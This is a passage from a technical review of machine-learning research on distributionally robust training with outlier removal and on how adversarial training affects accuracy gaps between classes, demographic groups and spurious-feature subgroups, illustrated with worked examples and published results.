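DORO made training steadier, but accuracy still fluctuated more than under ERM. From one pass through the CelebA data to the next, CVaR's worst-group accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 21 points. DORO reduced this to 17, compared with 9 for ERM. The result therefore depends heavily on which version of the model the developer keeps. Zhai and colleagues chose it by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, the worst-group accuracy of CVaR with DORO fell from 72.2% to 45.4%, no better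 than ERM's 45.8%. Choosing by CVaR or by DORO's own loss gave about 40%.

Zhai and colleagues present DORO as a positive answer to the question Hashimoto and colleagues left open. This evidence supports that answer only for developers who have some group labels. Zhai and colleagues regard choosing a model without such labels as an open problem.

### Two explanations for the same data

DORO's theory assumes that losses are never negative, that outliers make up at most a fraction ε of the data (and less than half), and that very high losses are rare on clean data. Under these assumptions, the model with the lowest DORO loss has a CVaR on clean data that is close to the best possible. In the CVaR version, the gap shrinks at least as fast as √ε, and faster if high losses are even rarer.

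Another theorem directly bounds the worst group's loss, which is at most three times the DORO loss unless it is already below a certain threshold. This bound is loose. In the running example with ε = 3%, it is no lower than 2.7, while the minority's actual loss is 0.9.

Zhai and colleagues also proved that no other method can improve on the first guarantee by more than a constant factor. Their proof shows why the problem is hard. Suppose training has to choose between two models:

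- Model A has a loss of 0 on 97 examples and 3.0 on the other three.
- Model B has a loss of 0.45 on all 100.

If the three examples are genuine, CVaR at 10% is 0.9 for model A and 0.45 for model B, so B is better. If they are errors, A makes no mistakes on clean data and is better by 0.45. The training data are identical in both cases, so whichever model a method picks will be 0.45 worse than the other in one of them. More computing power or a better algorithm cannot change that.

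### Outliers with low losses

The guarantees for DORO apply to the model with the lowest DORO loss, which training may not find. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, point out that DORO's step-by-step algorithm has no proof of convergence. They also describe a very simple task on which it fails, estimating the mean of a set of points.

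The loss here is the squared distance between the estimate and each point, and α is 1, so DORO reduces to a trimmed loss. The clean points follow a normal distribution around zero in d dimensions. When d is large, nearly all of them lie about √d from the centre. The attacker puts all the outliers at a single point, also √d from the centre, so they are no farther out than the clean points.

With 10,000 dimensions and 10% outliers, the average of all the data is 10 units from the true mean, toward the outliers. The squared distance from this average is 8,100 to an outlier and about 10,100 to a typical clean point. If the algorithm starts at this average, it therefore keeps every outlier and discards clean points, which moves the estimate to about 11 units from the true mean.

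A better search would not solve this, because wrongly keeping the outliers gives a lower trimmed loss (about 9,900) than removing them (10,000). Fake examples that closely resemble each other can be easier to fit than real ones, which vary.

Li and colleagues also criticise an earlier approach that builds an allowance for outliers into the ambiguity set. They prove that the practical version of this approach becomes CVaR if the Wasserstein radius is zero and nothing limits how spread out the data may be. With an allowance of 3%, it would then train on the 97% of examples with the highest losses, dropping the best-fitted examples and keeping the errors.

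### A guarantee without subgroups

Li and colleagues' own method treats the two problems separately. For shifts after training, it uses DRO with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far examples have to move. For linear models and convex losses with a limited slope, such as the loss in logistic regression, this worst case has a simple form:

worst-case loss = average loss + ρ × ζ × ‖w‖

Here ρ is the radius of the ambiguity set, ζ is the steepest slope of the loss, and ‖w‖ is the size of the model's parameters. This kind of DRO amounts to ERM with a penalty on large parameters.

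To handle outliers in the training data, the method uses a robust estimate in place of the ordinary weighted average of the inputs that each parameter update depends on. The estimator finds the direction in which the points vary most, lowers the weight of those farthest out in that direction, and repeats. In the example with 10,000 dimensions, the variance is about 900 in the direction of the outliers and about 1 in every other direction, so the outliers stand out clearly even though their losses are low.

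If an attacker replaces a fraction ε of the data with anything, the trained model's worst-case loss exceeds the best possible by at most an amount proportional to √ε. Reducing the corrupted share from 4% to 1% halves this bound. The proof assumes that the clean inputs have limited variance in every direction and does not cover neural networks.

We can infer almost nothing about subgroups from the guarantee. Li and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance partly because methods that reweight examples, such as CVaR, are sensitive to extreme points. But reweighting is how CVaR protects a minority. If the two models in the original running example have parameters of the same size, they get the same penalty. The method then chooses by average loss and keeps the first model, as ERM does.

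A minority would benefit from the guarantee if its distribution lay inside the ambiguity set. This requires a large radius, which makes the penalty push all the parameters towards zero. It also requires the group to have the same mix of labels as everyone else, because the method allows inputs to move but not labels to change. The attacker may also replace any fraction ε of the data, so a group that makes up less than ε of the data could disappear from the training set without affecting the guarantee.

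### Checking the features before adding weight

Other methods look for outliers without using the loss. *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi, 2022) added such a check to Just Train Twice, which repeats the training examples that a first model gets wrong. Some of these examples are mislabeled, and repeating those does harm.

The check uses the features that the network computes just before its prediction. It measures how far each example lies from its class average, relative to how much the class varies in that direction. The second round of training gives misclassified examples extra weight by repeating them, except those that lie unusually far out. Examples that fail the check, including any from the minority, stay in the training data at their normal weight.

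Chen and colleagues tested the method on MultiNLI and on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset in which the model judges whether evidence supports a claim. In both datasets, negation words are the spurious feature. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy was 72.0% with ERM, 75.5% with Just Train Twice and 77.3% with the check. On FEVER, the check raised average accuracy from 86.8% to 87.4%, but worst-group accuracy stayed at about 50%.

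The researchers also inspected 100 examples that failed the check and 100 that passed it in each dataset. In FEVER, they found 24 annotation errors among the examples that failed and one among those that passed. In MultiNLI, they found ten among those that failed and four among those that passed. Examples that failed were more likely to be mislabelled, but most were labelled correctly. Discarding every failed example from FEVER would remove about three correctly labelled examples for every mislabelled one.

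### Clustering by gradient

Two examples can have the same loss but different gradients, meaning that the model's parameters would have to change in different ways to fit each one better. *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering* (Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues, 2022) uses this to separate minorities from errors. Its method, GRASP, represents each example by its gradient.

In logistic regression, with labels of 0 and 1, the gradient is easy to calculate:

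gradient = (predicted probability − label) × (input, 1)

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to label 1 for two examples whose true label is 0. Both have a loss of 2.3. If their inputs are (2, 0) and (−1, 3), their gradients are (1.8, 0, 0.9) and (−0.9, 2.7, 0.9), so training on them would change the model in quite different ways. Examples that the model already fits have gradients close to zero.

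Zeng and colleagues expect the members of a minority to need similar changes, so that their gradients form a cluster. Random errors should need changes unlike those of any group or of each other. GRASP works in four steps:

1. Train a model with ERM and compute the gradient of every training example.
2. Within each class, measure how much the directions of the gradients differ.
3. Run a clustering algorithm that treats dense regions as groups and isolated points as outliers.
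4. Discard the outliers and train with group DRO on the groups found.

On Waterbirds, the groups found by clustering gradients matched the true groups fairly well, scoring 0.75 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would give. The same algorithm scored 0.04 when it clustered image features instead.

Zeng and colleagues then compared worst-group accuracy without using any group labels, even for choosing settings. Only group DRO received the true labels. The results, in percent, were:

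| Method | Synthetic data, 5% of labels flipped | Waterbirds | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.3 | 60.8 | 47.1 |
| CVaR with DORO | 60.0 | 58.9 | 47.1 |
| GRASP | 80.0 | 68.5 | 47.4 |
| Group DRO with true labels | 80.0 | 86.7 | 46.3 |

GRASP did well on the synthetic data, which the researchers had designed to illustrate the problem. The worst-group accuracies on that data are all multiples of one fifteenth, so the worst group may have had only 15 test examples, in which case GRASP's lead over DORO is three examples. On Waterbirds, GRASP beat ERM by eight points, but an earlier method that clusters features reached 75.2%. On COMPAS, no method made a real difference.

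Zeng and colleagues also corrupted Waterbirds by flipping 2% of the labels and distorting 3% of the images. This would be the most useful test, but the results are hard to trust. The accuracies for two of the methods, including GRASP, match their CivilComments accuracies to four digits, which suggests a copying error.

### Hospitals and survival times in 2025 and 2026

Recent work extends the combination of DRO and outlier removal to settings where DORO does not apply directly. One is survival analysis, which predicts the time until an event such as a patient's death. A common loss compares each patient who died with all the patients who were still under observation then. No patient has a separate loss, so a method cannot sort patients by loss and drop those with the highest.

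Kim and colleagues (2026) solve this with two sets of weights. The first set lowers the loss by shifting weight away from suspected outliers, and the second raises it by shifting weight towards the patients whom the model serves worst. A patient's second weight can be at most 1/α times the first, so a patient whose first weight is zero also has a second weight of zero. Training updates both sets and the model in turn. For ordinary losses, the method includes DORO with CVaR as a special case.

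Kim and colleagues report much better worst-group performance on two standard survival datasets, and stable training on contaminated data where chi-squared DRO was unstable. But the method still identifies suspected outliers by their effect on the loss, so an example it flags could be either an outlier or a member of a minority. The first step could remove the weight from a small group of patients with an unusual course of disease.

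In federated learning, what counts as an outlier can differ between participants. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of measurements from healthy young adults, which are normal among athletes but would look like outliers among elderly patients. A record that one hospital discards could be a valuable rare case for another.

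Their method prepares the model for the worst mixture of participants and for shifts in the data. The developer also supplies a function h that gives suspicious examples a high score, and training subtracts this score from the loss. In the running example, a score of 2.5 for the three errors would reduce their loss from 3.0 to 0.5, below the minority's 0.9, so the minority would again have the highest losses.

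The score adds information that the losses lack, such as the fact that a blood value is physically impossible. But it can also exclude a minority from the data. Wang and colleagues suggest that a developer building a model for young people could give older patients high scores. This is reasonable unless some older patients end up using the model, in which case it is harmful.

### Telling a small group from a cluster of errors

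Systematic mistakes are much harder to detect than scattered ones, which have little in common. If an annotator mislabels every photograph of one rare species, those photographs will share features, gradients and high losses, as a genuine minority would. GRASP would probably treat them as a group, and group DRO would then give them extra weight. Conversely, a genuine group of only two or three isolated examples looks like scattered errors.

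Someone then has to supply information from outside the training data, most directly by checking labels. In the running example, rechecking the 13 examples with the highest losses would be enough, since these are the three errors and the ten minority examples. If a second annotator confirms the labels of a cluster, that is evidence that the cluster is a real group. This does not work where no second opinion is possible, as with a record of whether somebody reoffended.

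A set of trusted examples can also help, because it should include members of a real group but not a cluster of errors. The set has to be large enough to include the group. A random sample of 50 trusted examples will almost certainly include someone from a group that makes up 10% of the population, but it has a 60% chance of missing a group that makes up 1%. The developer needs about 300 examples for a 95% chance of including at least one member of the smaller group.

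## Does training against adversarial attacks widen accuracy gaps?

Adversarial training usually widens the accuracy gaps between classes, even when every class has the same number of examples. In the best-known experiment, the error rate on ordinary photographs of cats rose from about a tenth to about a third, while the error rate on cars rose by only four percentage points. Giving hard classes more weight or stronger attacks during training recovers some of the lost accuracy. But where we can compare, accuracy on ordinary inputs from the worst class was still lower than under standard training. There is much less evidence about demographic groups.

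### How an attack becomes part of training

Standard training works out how the loss depends on the model's parameters and adjusts them to lower it. An attacker can work out how the loss depends on the pixels of an image and adjust those to raise it. Adversarial training does both in turn. The usual version, projected gradient descent (PGD), treats each training image as follows:

1. Start from the image, or from a random point close to it.
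2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Change every pixel by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel has moved further than a limit ε from its original value, move it back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often ten times.
6. Adjust the model's parameters to lower the loss on the changed image, keeping the original label.

For CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs, ε is usually 8/255, or 8 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

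The worst change to a linear model's input can be calculated directly, without a search. Suppose a model computes the score 3x₁ − x₂ and predicts "cat" if the score is positive. A cat with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2 has a score of 1.3. If ε is 0.1, the most harmful change lowers x₁ by 0.1 and raises x₂ by 0.1. The score drops to 0.9, and the logistic loss rises from 0.24 to 0.34. The model then trains on the input (0.4, 0.3) with the label "cat".

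### Clean errors and errors under attack

Each class now has two error rates. The clean error is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model gets wrong. The error under attack is the share that it gets wrong when an attacker may change each input within the limit. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, split the second rate into two parts:

error under attack = clean error + boundary error

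The boundary error is the share of inputs that the model gets right until an attacker changes them.

Xu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are equal in size. The error rates for the two hardest and the two easiest classes, in percent, were:

| Class | Clean, standard training | Clean, adversarial training | Under attack, standard training | Under attack, adversarial training |
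|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3 | 34.8 | 100 | 82.7 |
| Dog | 10.0 | 26.9 | 100 | 66.4 |
| Ship | 3.5 | 6.4 | 100 | 40.8 |
| Car | 1.8 | 6.1 | 100 | 34.3 |

Average clean error over all ten classes was about 7% after standard training and 15.5% after adversarial training. Elsewhere in the paper, the clean error for cats after adversarial training is 32.8%.

Adversarial training widened the accuracy gap between cats and cars both on clean inputs and under attack. On clean inputs, the gap grew from 9.5 to 28.7 points because accuracy fell sharply for cats and much less for cars. Under attack, it grew from zero to 48.4 points because accuracy rose far more for cars than for cats. The standard model had no gap under attack only because it misclassified every image, so the gap can widen there even as accuracy improves for the worst class.

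More than half of the gap under attack (28.7 of the 48.4 points) comes from errors the model makes even on clean images. A fix that only protects cat images against attacks would not reduce that part of the gap.

### Why hard classes lose most

The clean error roughly tripled for both cats and cars, so the gap might have widened only because the model got worse overall. To check whether this is the full explanation, Xu and colleagues analysed an artificial problem in which the average error changes little. It has two equally common, normally distributed classes, and the hard class is more spread out than the easy one.

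An attacker moves every example towards the other class by ε, so adversarial training fits the boundary that would be best if the two classes were closer together. The easy class is tightly packed, so a boundary too near its centre causes many errors. As the classes approach each other, the best boundary therefore moves towards the hard class.

Suppose the easy class has its centre at −3 and a standard deviation of 1, the hard class has its centre at 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and ε is 1. Standard training puts the boundary at −0.78, and adversarial training puts it at −0.34. The error rates, in percent, are then:

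| Training | Easy class, clean | Hard class, clean | Easy class, under attack | Hard class, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.3 | 3.0 | 11.0 | 8.3 |
| Adversarial | 0.4 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 12.1 |

In this example, adversarial training lowers the average error under attack from 9.6% to 8.5%. But only the easy class benefits, and the hard class does worse even under attack. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the easy classes also lost clean accuracy and the hard ones gained some protection. The example explains why accuracy losses are uneven, but not why accuracy falls overall.

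In photographs, a class seems to be hard to classify mainly because other classes look like it. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, found that models mistook cats for dogs about as often as dogs for cats. In CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 families, models often confused classes of people with each other but almost never mistook a person for a reptile. An attacker therefore needs only a small change to make a model mistake a cat for something else. Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, found the same pattern under attack, with most of the confusion among cats, dogs, birds, deer and frogs. Their adversarially trained model correctly classified 71.9% of attacked ships and 21.2% of attacked cats.

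If similarity is the cause, the same classes should be hard for every model, and they mostly are. When Benz and colleagues changed the network and the optimiser, the ranking of the classes stayed much the same. Adversarial training also left the ranking similar but widened the differences in accuracy between them. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) examined 17 published CIFAR-10 models built to resist attacks. Cats were the least protected class in 13 of them and dogs in the other four.

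Shah and colleagues also report that models with higher average protection scores had larger gaps in that score between classes, and they take this as evidence that robustness and fairness conflict. The evidence is weak because the score rises with a model's confidence, which can widen the gap by itself. The models with the smallest and largest gaps (0.11 and 0.43) were about equally accurate under actual attacks (73.7% and 72.9%). The model with the largest gap also had the higher score for its weakest class (0.22 compared with 0.05).

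### When one class is smaller

Minority subgroups are small, and many are also hard to classify. In *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) studied the effect of size alone. They assumed two normally distributed classes with the same spread, one R times as common as the other, and calculated the best linear classifier's errors on clean data with and without protection against attacks.

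One of their examples has 52 features. Four are strong, with an average of 1 in one class and −1 in the other. The other 48 are weak, with averages of 0.5 and −0.5. Each feature has a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker can shift it by 0.75, which is enough to reverse a weak feature but not a strong one. The clean errors are:

minority error = Φ( ln R / (2T) − U )

majority error = Φ( −ln R / (2T) − U )

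Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. U measures how well the features the model uses separate the classes on clean inputs, and T measures how well they separate them after an attack. A standard classifier ignores attacks and uses all the features, so both numbers are √(4 × 1² + 48 × 0.5²) = 4. A robust classifier drops the weak features, which lowers U to √4 × 1 = 2. The attacker also weakens the strong features, so T is √4 × 0.25 = 0.5.

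With equal classes and with a majority 7.4 times the size of the minority, the clean errors in percent are:

| Classifier | Class sizes | Minority error | Majority error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Equal | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Standard | 7.4 to 1 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Robust | Equal | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Robust | 7.4 to 1 | 50 | 0.003 |

When the two classes are equal in size, robust training raises the error of each by 2.3 percentage points. Under standard training, class imbalance barely raises the minority's error. But robust training on imbalanced classes raises the minority's error to 50%, while the majority's error falls back almost to its level under standard training. When attacks make the two classes hard to tell apart, the classifier relies more on which class is more common.

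Hu and colleagues proved that adversarial training widens the gap for any degree of imbalance and any position of the two classes, as long as the distributions are normal with the same spread, the classifier is linear and the data are unlimited. The result fails for some distributions in which extreme values are common. With the Cauchy distribution, if the imbalance is large enough, the standard and robust classifiers both assign every example to the majority class, so adversarial training does not change the gap. If the classes are far apart compared with the imbalance, adversarial training raises the minority's accuracy and lowers the majority's.

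Their experimental results were similarly mixed. On artificial data and handwritten digits, adversarial training widened the gap, and widened it more as the imbalance between classes rose from 2:1 to 10:1. On CIFAR-10 images of cats and dogs, it barely widened the gap at 5:1 and 10:1. At those ratios, the standard model already misclassified nearly every image of the smaller class, so accuracy on that class could hardly fall further.

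These results are about classes. A demographic group usually contains people from both classes, so moving the decision boundary can harm some members and help others. We cannot use the theory to predict how the group's overall accuracy will change.

### How close each demographic group lies to the boundary

Researchers studying demographic groups first asked whether attackers can fool a model more easily about some groups than others. Even if two models classify everyone correctly when not under attack, an attacker might be able to fool the first model about 70% of one group and 30% of another, but the second model about 30% of each.

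Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, measured this by the share of a group that the model classifies correctly and that lies further than a distance τ from the decision boundary, where the prediction changes:

safe share of group P = (correct examples in P with distance above τ) / (all examples in P)

The exact distance is easy to compute for a linear model but not for a deep network, so the researchers estimated it using upper and lower bounds. A successful attack gives an upper bound, because the boundary can be no further away than the altered image. Randomised smoothing, which averages a model's predictions over many noisy copies of an image, gives a lower bound for the smoothed model. On linear models, where the researchers could check the estimates against the exact distance, estimates from attacks were right about whether a subgroup was more or less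 robust than the rest in 83% of cases, and those from smoothing in 67%.

They applied these measures to five common networks that estimate a person's age group from a photograph. In the UTKFace dataset, faces labelled "black" were less robust than others in all the networks, and faces labelled "asian" were more robust. In another dataset, Adience, robustness hardly differed between the sexes. Some other subgroups were robust in one network and not in another, so the pattern depends on the model as well as the data.

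The safe share also falls when a model misclassifies more of a group, and these networks correctly classified only 68% to 71% of UTKFace faces. Part of the difference between groups may therefore be an ordinary accuracy gap. Nanda and colleagues reduced the differences by adding a term to the training loss that penalizes them.

All these networks had standard training, so the results show which groups an attacker could exploit most easily, but not whether adversarial training would raise or lower those groups' accuracy. The closest evidence comes from income records and concerns measures other than accuracy. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) reports that adversarial training on the Adult dataset hardly changed the gap in positive predictions between men and women on clean inputs. It also cites an earlier study in which adversarial training worsened a measure based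 on equalised odds.

### More weight or stronger attacks for hard classes

CIFAR-10's classes are already equal in size, so showing the model each class equally often cannot close the gaps, and a fix has to be based on each class's errors. Xu and colleagues start from an adversarially trained model and require that no class's clean error or boundary error exceed the average by more than a set margin, such as 5 points. They regularly check each class on validation data. If a class exceeds the margin, they can give its errors more weight or train it against stronger attacks by raising its ε, up to twice the normal limit.

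The resulting errors on CIFAR-10, in percent, were:

| Training | Average, clean | Worst class, clean | Average, under attack | Worst class, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 15.5 | 33.8 | 56.4 | 82.7 |
| With class weights | 16.0 | 22.5 | 57.6 | 73.3 |
| With class-specific attacks | 16.9 | 24.9 | 51.9 | 75.5 |
| With both | 17.0 | 26.8 | 52.7 | 69.5 |

Weights worked best for clean errors, cutting the worst class's error by 11 points while raising the average error by only half a point. Combining weights with stronger training attacks worked best under attack. An experiment on the deer class suggests why weights alone are not enough there. Giving more weight to the boundary error for deer lowered that error but raised the clean error for deer. Stronger training attacks lowered the boundary error without raising the clean error.

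Average error does not always get worse. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the combination lowered the worst class's clean error from 19.8% to 12.8% and the average from 9.4% to 7.7%.

Benz and colleagues used a simpler rule but lost more average accuracy. After each pass through the data, they raised the weight of every class with below-average accuracy by 0.05 and lowered the others by the same amount. On clean CIFAR-10 images, this narrowed the gap between the worst class and the average from about 30 points to about 10. Average accuracy fell from 78.9% to 75% on clean images and from 48.8% to 40.2% under attack. Accuracy on cats, the worst class, rose about 7 points under attack, so the gap narrowed partly because the worst class improved and partly because the others got worse.

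Later methods refine the same two ideas. *FERD* (2025) describes one that sets the attack strength for each class and corrects for attacks pushing images into some classes more often than others.

### DRO over classes and sharper labels

Choosing class weights by a rule of thumb resembles group DRO, with classes as the groups and losses measured on attacked inputs. Zhi and colleagues make the connection explicit:

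minimise over θ: max over w of Σ w_k × (average loss of class k under attack)

The weights w add up to one. Some earlier methods let them take any values, as group DRO does. Zhi and colleagues instead keep the weights within a chi-squared ball around equal weights. This inner maximum has an explicit solution, so training does not have to search for the weights separately. When the ball is small enough that no weight reaches zero, the worst case is:

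average class loss + √r × standard deviation of the class losses

Here r is the ball's radius. If two classes have losses of 0.4 and 0.8 and r is 0.25, the worst case is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.7, with weights of 0.25 and 0.75. The objective therefore directly penalises differences in loss between classes, and the penalty grows with the radius. Zhi and colleagues report that their method outperformed earlier ones on several datasets. Other versions use CVaR or another measure of distance in place of the chi-squared ball.

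Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, change the labels instead of the weights. A soft label might assign 80% to cat and divide the remaining 20% among the other classes. A sharper label, such as 95% cat, pushes the model harder toward that answer. In a first test on CIFAR-10, they compared 80% labels for every class with 95% labels for hard classes and 65% labels for easy ones. With the varied labels, accuracy under attack for the two hardest classes rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%, while the average stayed at about 52%. Their full method takes its soft labels from a larger model and sharpens them for whichever classes the model being trained currently gets wrong most.

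This is a better trade-off than Benz and colleagues got with their weights, which lowered average accuracy under attack by more than 8 points for a similar gain on cats. The comparison is only rough because the two studies used different networks and settings.

### The worst class on clean inputs

Even with these repairs, adversarial training did not improve the worst class's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Xu and colleagues' best repair left that class with a clean error of 22.5%, about twice the 11.3% for cats under standard training. In Benz and colleagues' experiments, the repaired model correctly classified about 65% of the worst class's clean images, while the standard model correctly classified 83.7% of cats. The gains in Zhao and colleagues' first test were in accuracy under attack, so they do not change this comparison.

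In Xu and colleagues' experiment, shifting errors between classes could not have brought the worst class's error back to its level under standard training. The worst class's error can never be lower than the average, and the average clean error after adversarial training was 15.5%. Even if every class had the same error rate, the model would have misclassified 15.5% of cats, compared with 11.3% under standard training. Getting every class below 11.3% would require lowering the average below that level too.

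Someone who does not expect attacks can make accuracy more even across classes without adversarial training. When Benz and colleagues applied their weights to standard training, average accuracy fell from 92.9% to 91.1%, but accuracy on the worst class rose from about 84% to at least 88%.

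## Does training against attacks make a model rely on misleading cues?

Adversarial training can make a model rely more on spurious features, especially when the attacker has one budget to divide among all features. When each feature has its own limit, reliance on spurious features can rise or fall, depending on the data. On real images, adversarial training alone has mostly widened the accuracy gap caused by misleading backgrounds or left accuracy about the same. Combining it with group DRO gives much better results for the worst group.

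A spurious feature often predicts the wrong label for the minority subgroup, as a land background does for waterbirds. A model that relies more on such a feature can therefore lose accuracy on the minority while gaining it on the majority.

Research on shortcuts also uses the term "adversarial training" for a different method. This method trains a network's features so that a second model cannot predict the shortcut from them (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024). It does not alter the inputs.

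### Why an attacker's budget matters

In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) studied a linear model that predicts a number y from core and spurious features. The true value of y depends only on the core features, plus noise. The spurious features are correlated with the core features but add no further information about y. With unlimited data and no attacks, the best model therefore gives the spurious features no weight.

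Attacks change this. If θ contains the model's weights and the attacker has a budget of ε, the worst squared error on an example x is:

(|y − θ·x| + ε × s(θ))²

Here s(θ) is how far the attacker can move the prediction for each unit of budget. If the data and noise are normally distributed, the average of this error is:

0.36 × σ² + (0.80 × σ + ε × s(θ))²

σ is the typical size of the model's error without an attack. A model can lower this loss by predicting more accurately, which reduces σ, or by making itself harder to move, which reduces s(θ). The second route depends on how the budget works. There are three common limits, called norms:

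| Norm | What the attacker must keep below ε | s(θ), ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | The sum of the changes to all features | The largest weight |
| ℓ2 | The square root of the sum of squared changes | The square root of the sum of squared weights |
| ℓ∞ | The largest change to any feature | The sum of the weights |

Suppose the core and spurious features are nearly identical. A model with a weight of 1 on the core feature and 0 on the spurious one then makes nearly the same predictions as a model with ½ on each. Splitting the weight lowers s(θ) from 1 to 0.5 for an ℓ1 attack and from 1 to 0.71 for an ℓ2 attack, because the attacker can no longer use the whole budget on the only feature that matters and must either divide it or leave one feature intact.

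Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can change every feature by the full ε, so splitting the weight between two features of the same scale leaves s(θ) at 1. If the spurious feature's values are three times as large, a weight of one sixth on it has the same effect on the prediction as a weight of ½ did before, and s(θ) falls to 0.67. The attack disturbs this feature less because ε is smaller relative to its normal variation.

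The formula gives an exact threshold for a model with one core feature and one spurious feature. If their correlation is ρ, an ℓ∞ attack makes the model use the spurious feature only if that feature's scale is more than 1/ρ times the core feature's. With a correlation of 0.8, the spurious feature's scale must be more than 1.25 times the core feature's.

Moayeri and colleagues calculated the best weights for a model with two core and three spurious features. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, the spurious features' share of the squared weights rose as the allowed perturbation grew. Under ℓ∞ attacks, it stayed low until they scaled up the spurious features. They then broke the correlation between the core and spurious features. Models that used all the features lost more accuracy than models restricted to the core features, even when they had done better on the original data.

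### Twenty models on five datasets

Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 image networks that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet. Each was a ResNet-18 or ResNet-50 trained against ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks at one of five budgets. The team compared these networks with standard versions of both architectures on five datasets.

For Waterbirds, they froze each network and trained only a new last layer on the usual training set, in which the background matches the bird in 95% of images. They measured the gap in accuracy between test images with matching and mismatched backgrounds. All ten ℓ2 models and six of the ten ℓ∞ models had a larger gap than the corresponding standard network. The gap grew almost steadily with the attack budget.

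ImageNet-9 gave similar results. Its images show objects pasted onto backgrounds from other images of either the same class or a random class. Accuracy was lower with random backgrounds than with same-class ones, and nine of the ten ℓ2 models and five of the ten ℓ∞ models had a larger drop than the standard networks. The ResNet-50 with the largest ℓ2 budget lost 18.9% of its same-class accuracy when the backgrounds were random, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50.

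Moayeri and colleagues also tested two other datasets, RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet-1M, by adding noise either to the important part of each image or to the rest. As the ℓ2 budget used in training increased, noise on the important part mattered less relative to noise elsewhere. Models trained against ℓ∞ attacks showed this pattern on RIVAL10, which has ten broad classes, but not on Salient ImageNet-1M, which has 1,000. They suggest that backgrounds differ less between 1,000 fine-grained classes, so the spurious features have a smaller scale.

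Adversarial training also makes these networks less accurate in general. The ResNet-50 with the largest ℓ2 budget was right on 56.1% of ordinary ImageNet images, compared with 75.8% for the standard version. Accuracy fell by more than this on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of household objects in unusual places and positions. On images with added blur or noise, which leave the link between object and background intact, accuracy fell only in proportion to ordinary accuracy. This suggests that breaking that link caused the extra loss on ObjectNet, although ObjectNet also changes the angle of the objects.

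The evidence is stronger for ℓ2 than for ℓ∞ attacks. The Waterbirds counts concern the gap between groups, so they do not show how much accuracy the minority group lost. The networks faced attacks only during ImageNet training, so the experiment tests the features that adversarial training produces rather than the effect of attacking Waterbirds images during training.

Another experiment supports the proposed mechanism. Moayeri and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 images a red or green tint that usually matched their class, and trained networks on them without attacks. When the test images had the same link between tint and class, a more reliable tint made the networks more accurate under attack. This gain was up to four times as large as the gain without an attack. The tint changed one colour channel by a quarter of its full range, about eight times the usual ℓ∞ attack limit of 8/255, so a small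 attack could not hide it.

### When an attack weakens the misleading cue

In some of these tests, ℓ∞ training seemed to make models rely less on the background than standard training did. Moayeri and colleagues' theory can't explain this, because its standard model already gives spurious features no weight. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (January 2026), Wang and colleagues analysed a classifier that does use the spurious feature under standard training, so training against attacks can reduce its reliance on that feature.

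Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes whenever the model does. Wang and colleagues replaced it with two stages:

1. Find the best linear classifier for the clean training data.
2. Alter every training example to make that classifier's predictions worse, and find the best linear classifier for the altered data.

They then compared the two classifiers on clean test data in which the spurious feature was right half the time. The results depended on how often the spurious feature was right in the training data and how well each feature separated the classes. With moderately biased training data, training against ℓ∞ attacks improved accuracy on the balanced test for a wide range of features. With strongly biased data, it helped only if the core feature separated the classes better than the spurious one. Training against ℓ2 attacks produced no consistent gains.

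A case with two features shows how this happens. Let the core feature average μ₁ in one class and −μ₁ in the other. The spurious feature averages μ₂ and −μ₂, with the signs reversed for the minority. Each feature varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1. If a classifier gives the core feature a weight of 1 and the spurious feature a weight of t, then:

minority accuracy = Φ( (μ₁ − t × μ₂) / √(1 + t²) )

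majority accuracy = Φ( (μ₁ + t × μ₂) / √(1 + t²) )

Suppose μ₁ is 1, μ₂ is 1.5 and the minority makes up 30% of the training data. The best classifier for clean data has t = 0.20 and correctly classifies 75% of the minority and 90% of the majority.

An attacker who can change each feature by 0.5 moves both features towards the wrong class, which cuts the core feature's average signal from 1 to 0.5. The spurious feature's average signal over both groups is 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.6, and the attack cuts it to 0.1. The core feature loses half its signal and the spurious feature loses five sixths, so the second classifier relies more on the core feature. Its t is 0.07, minority accuracy rises to 81%, and majority accuracy falls to 87%.

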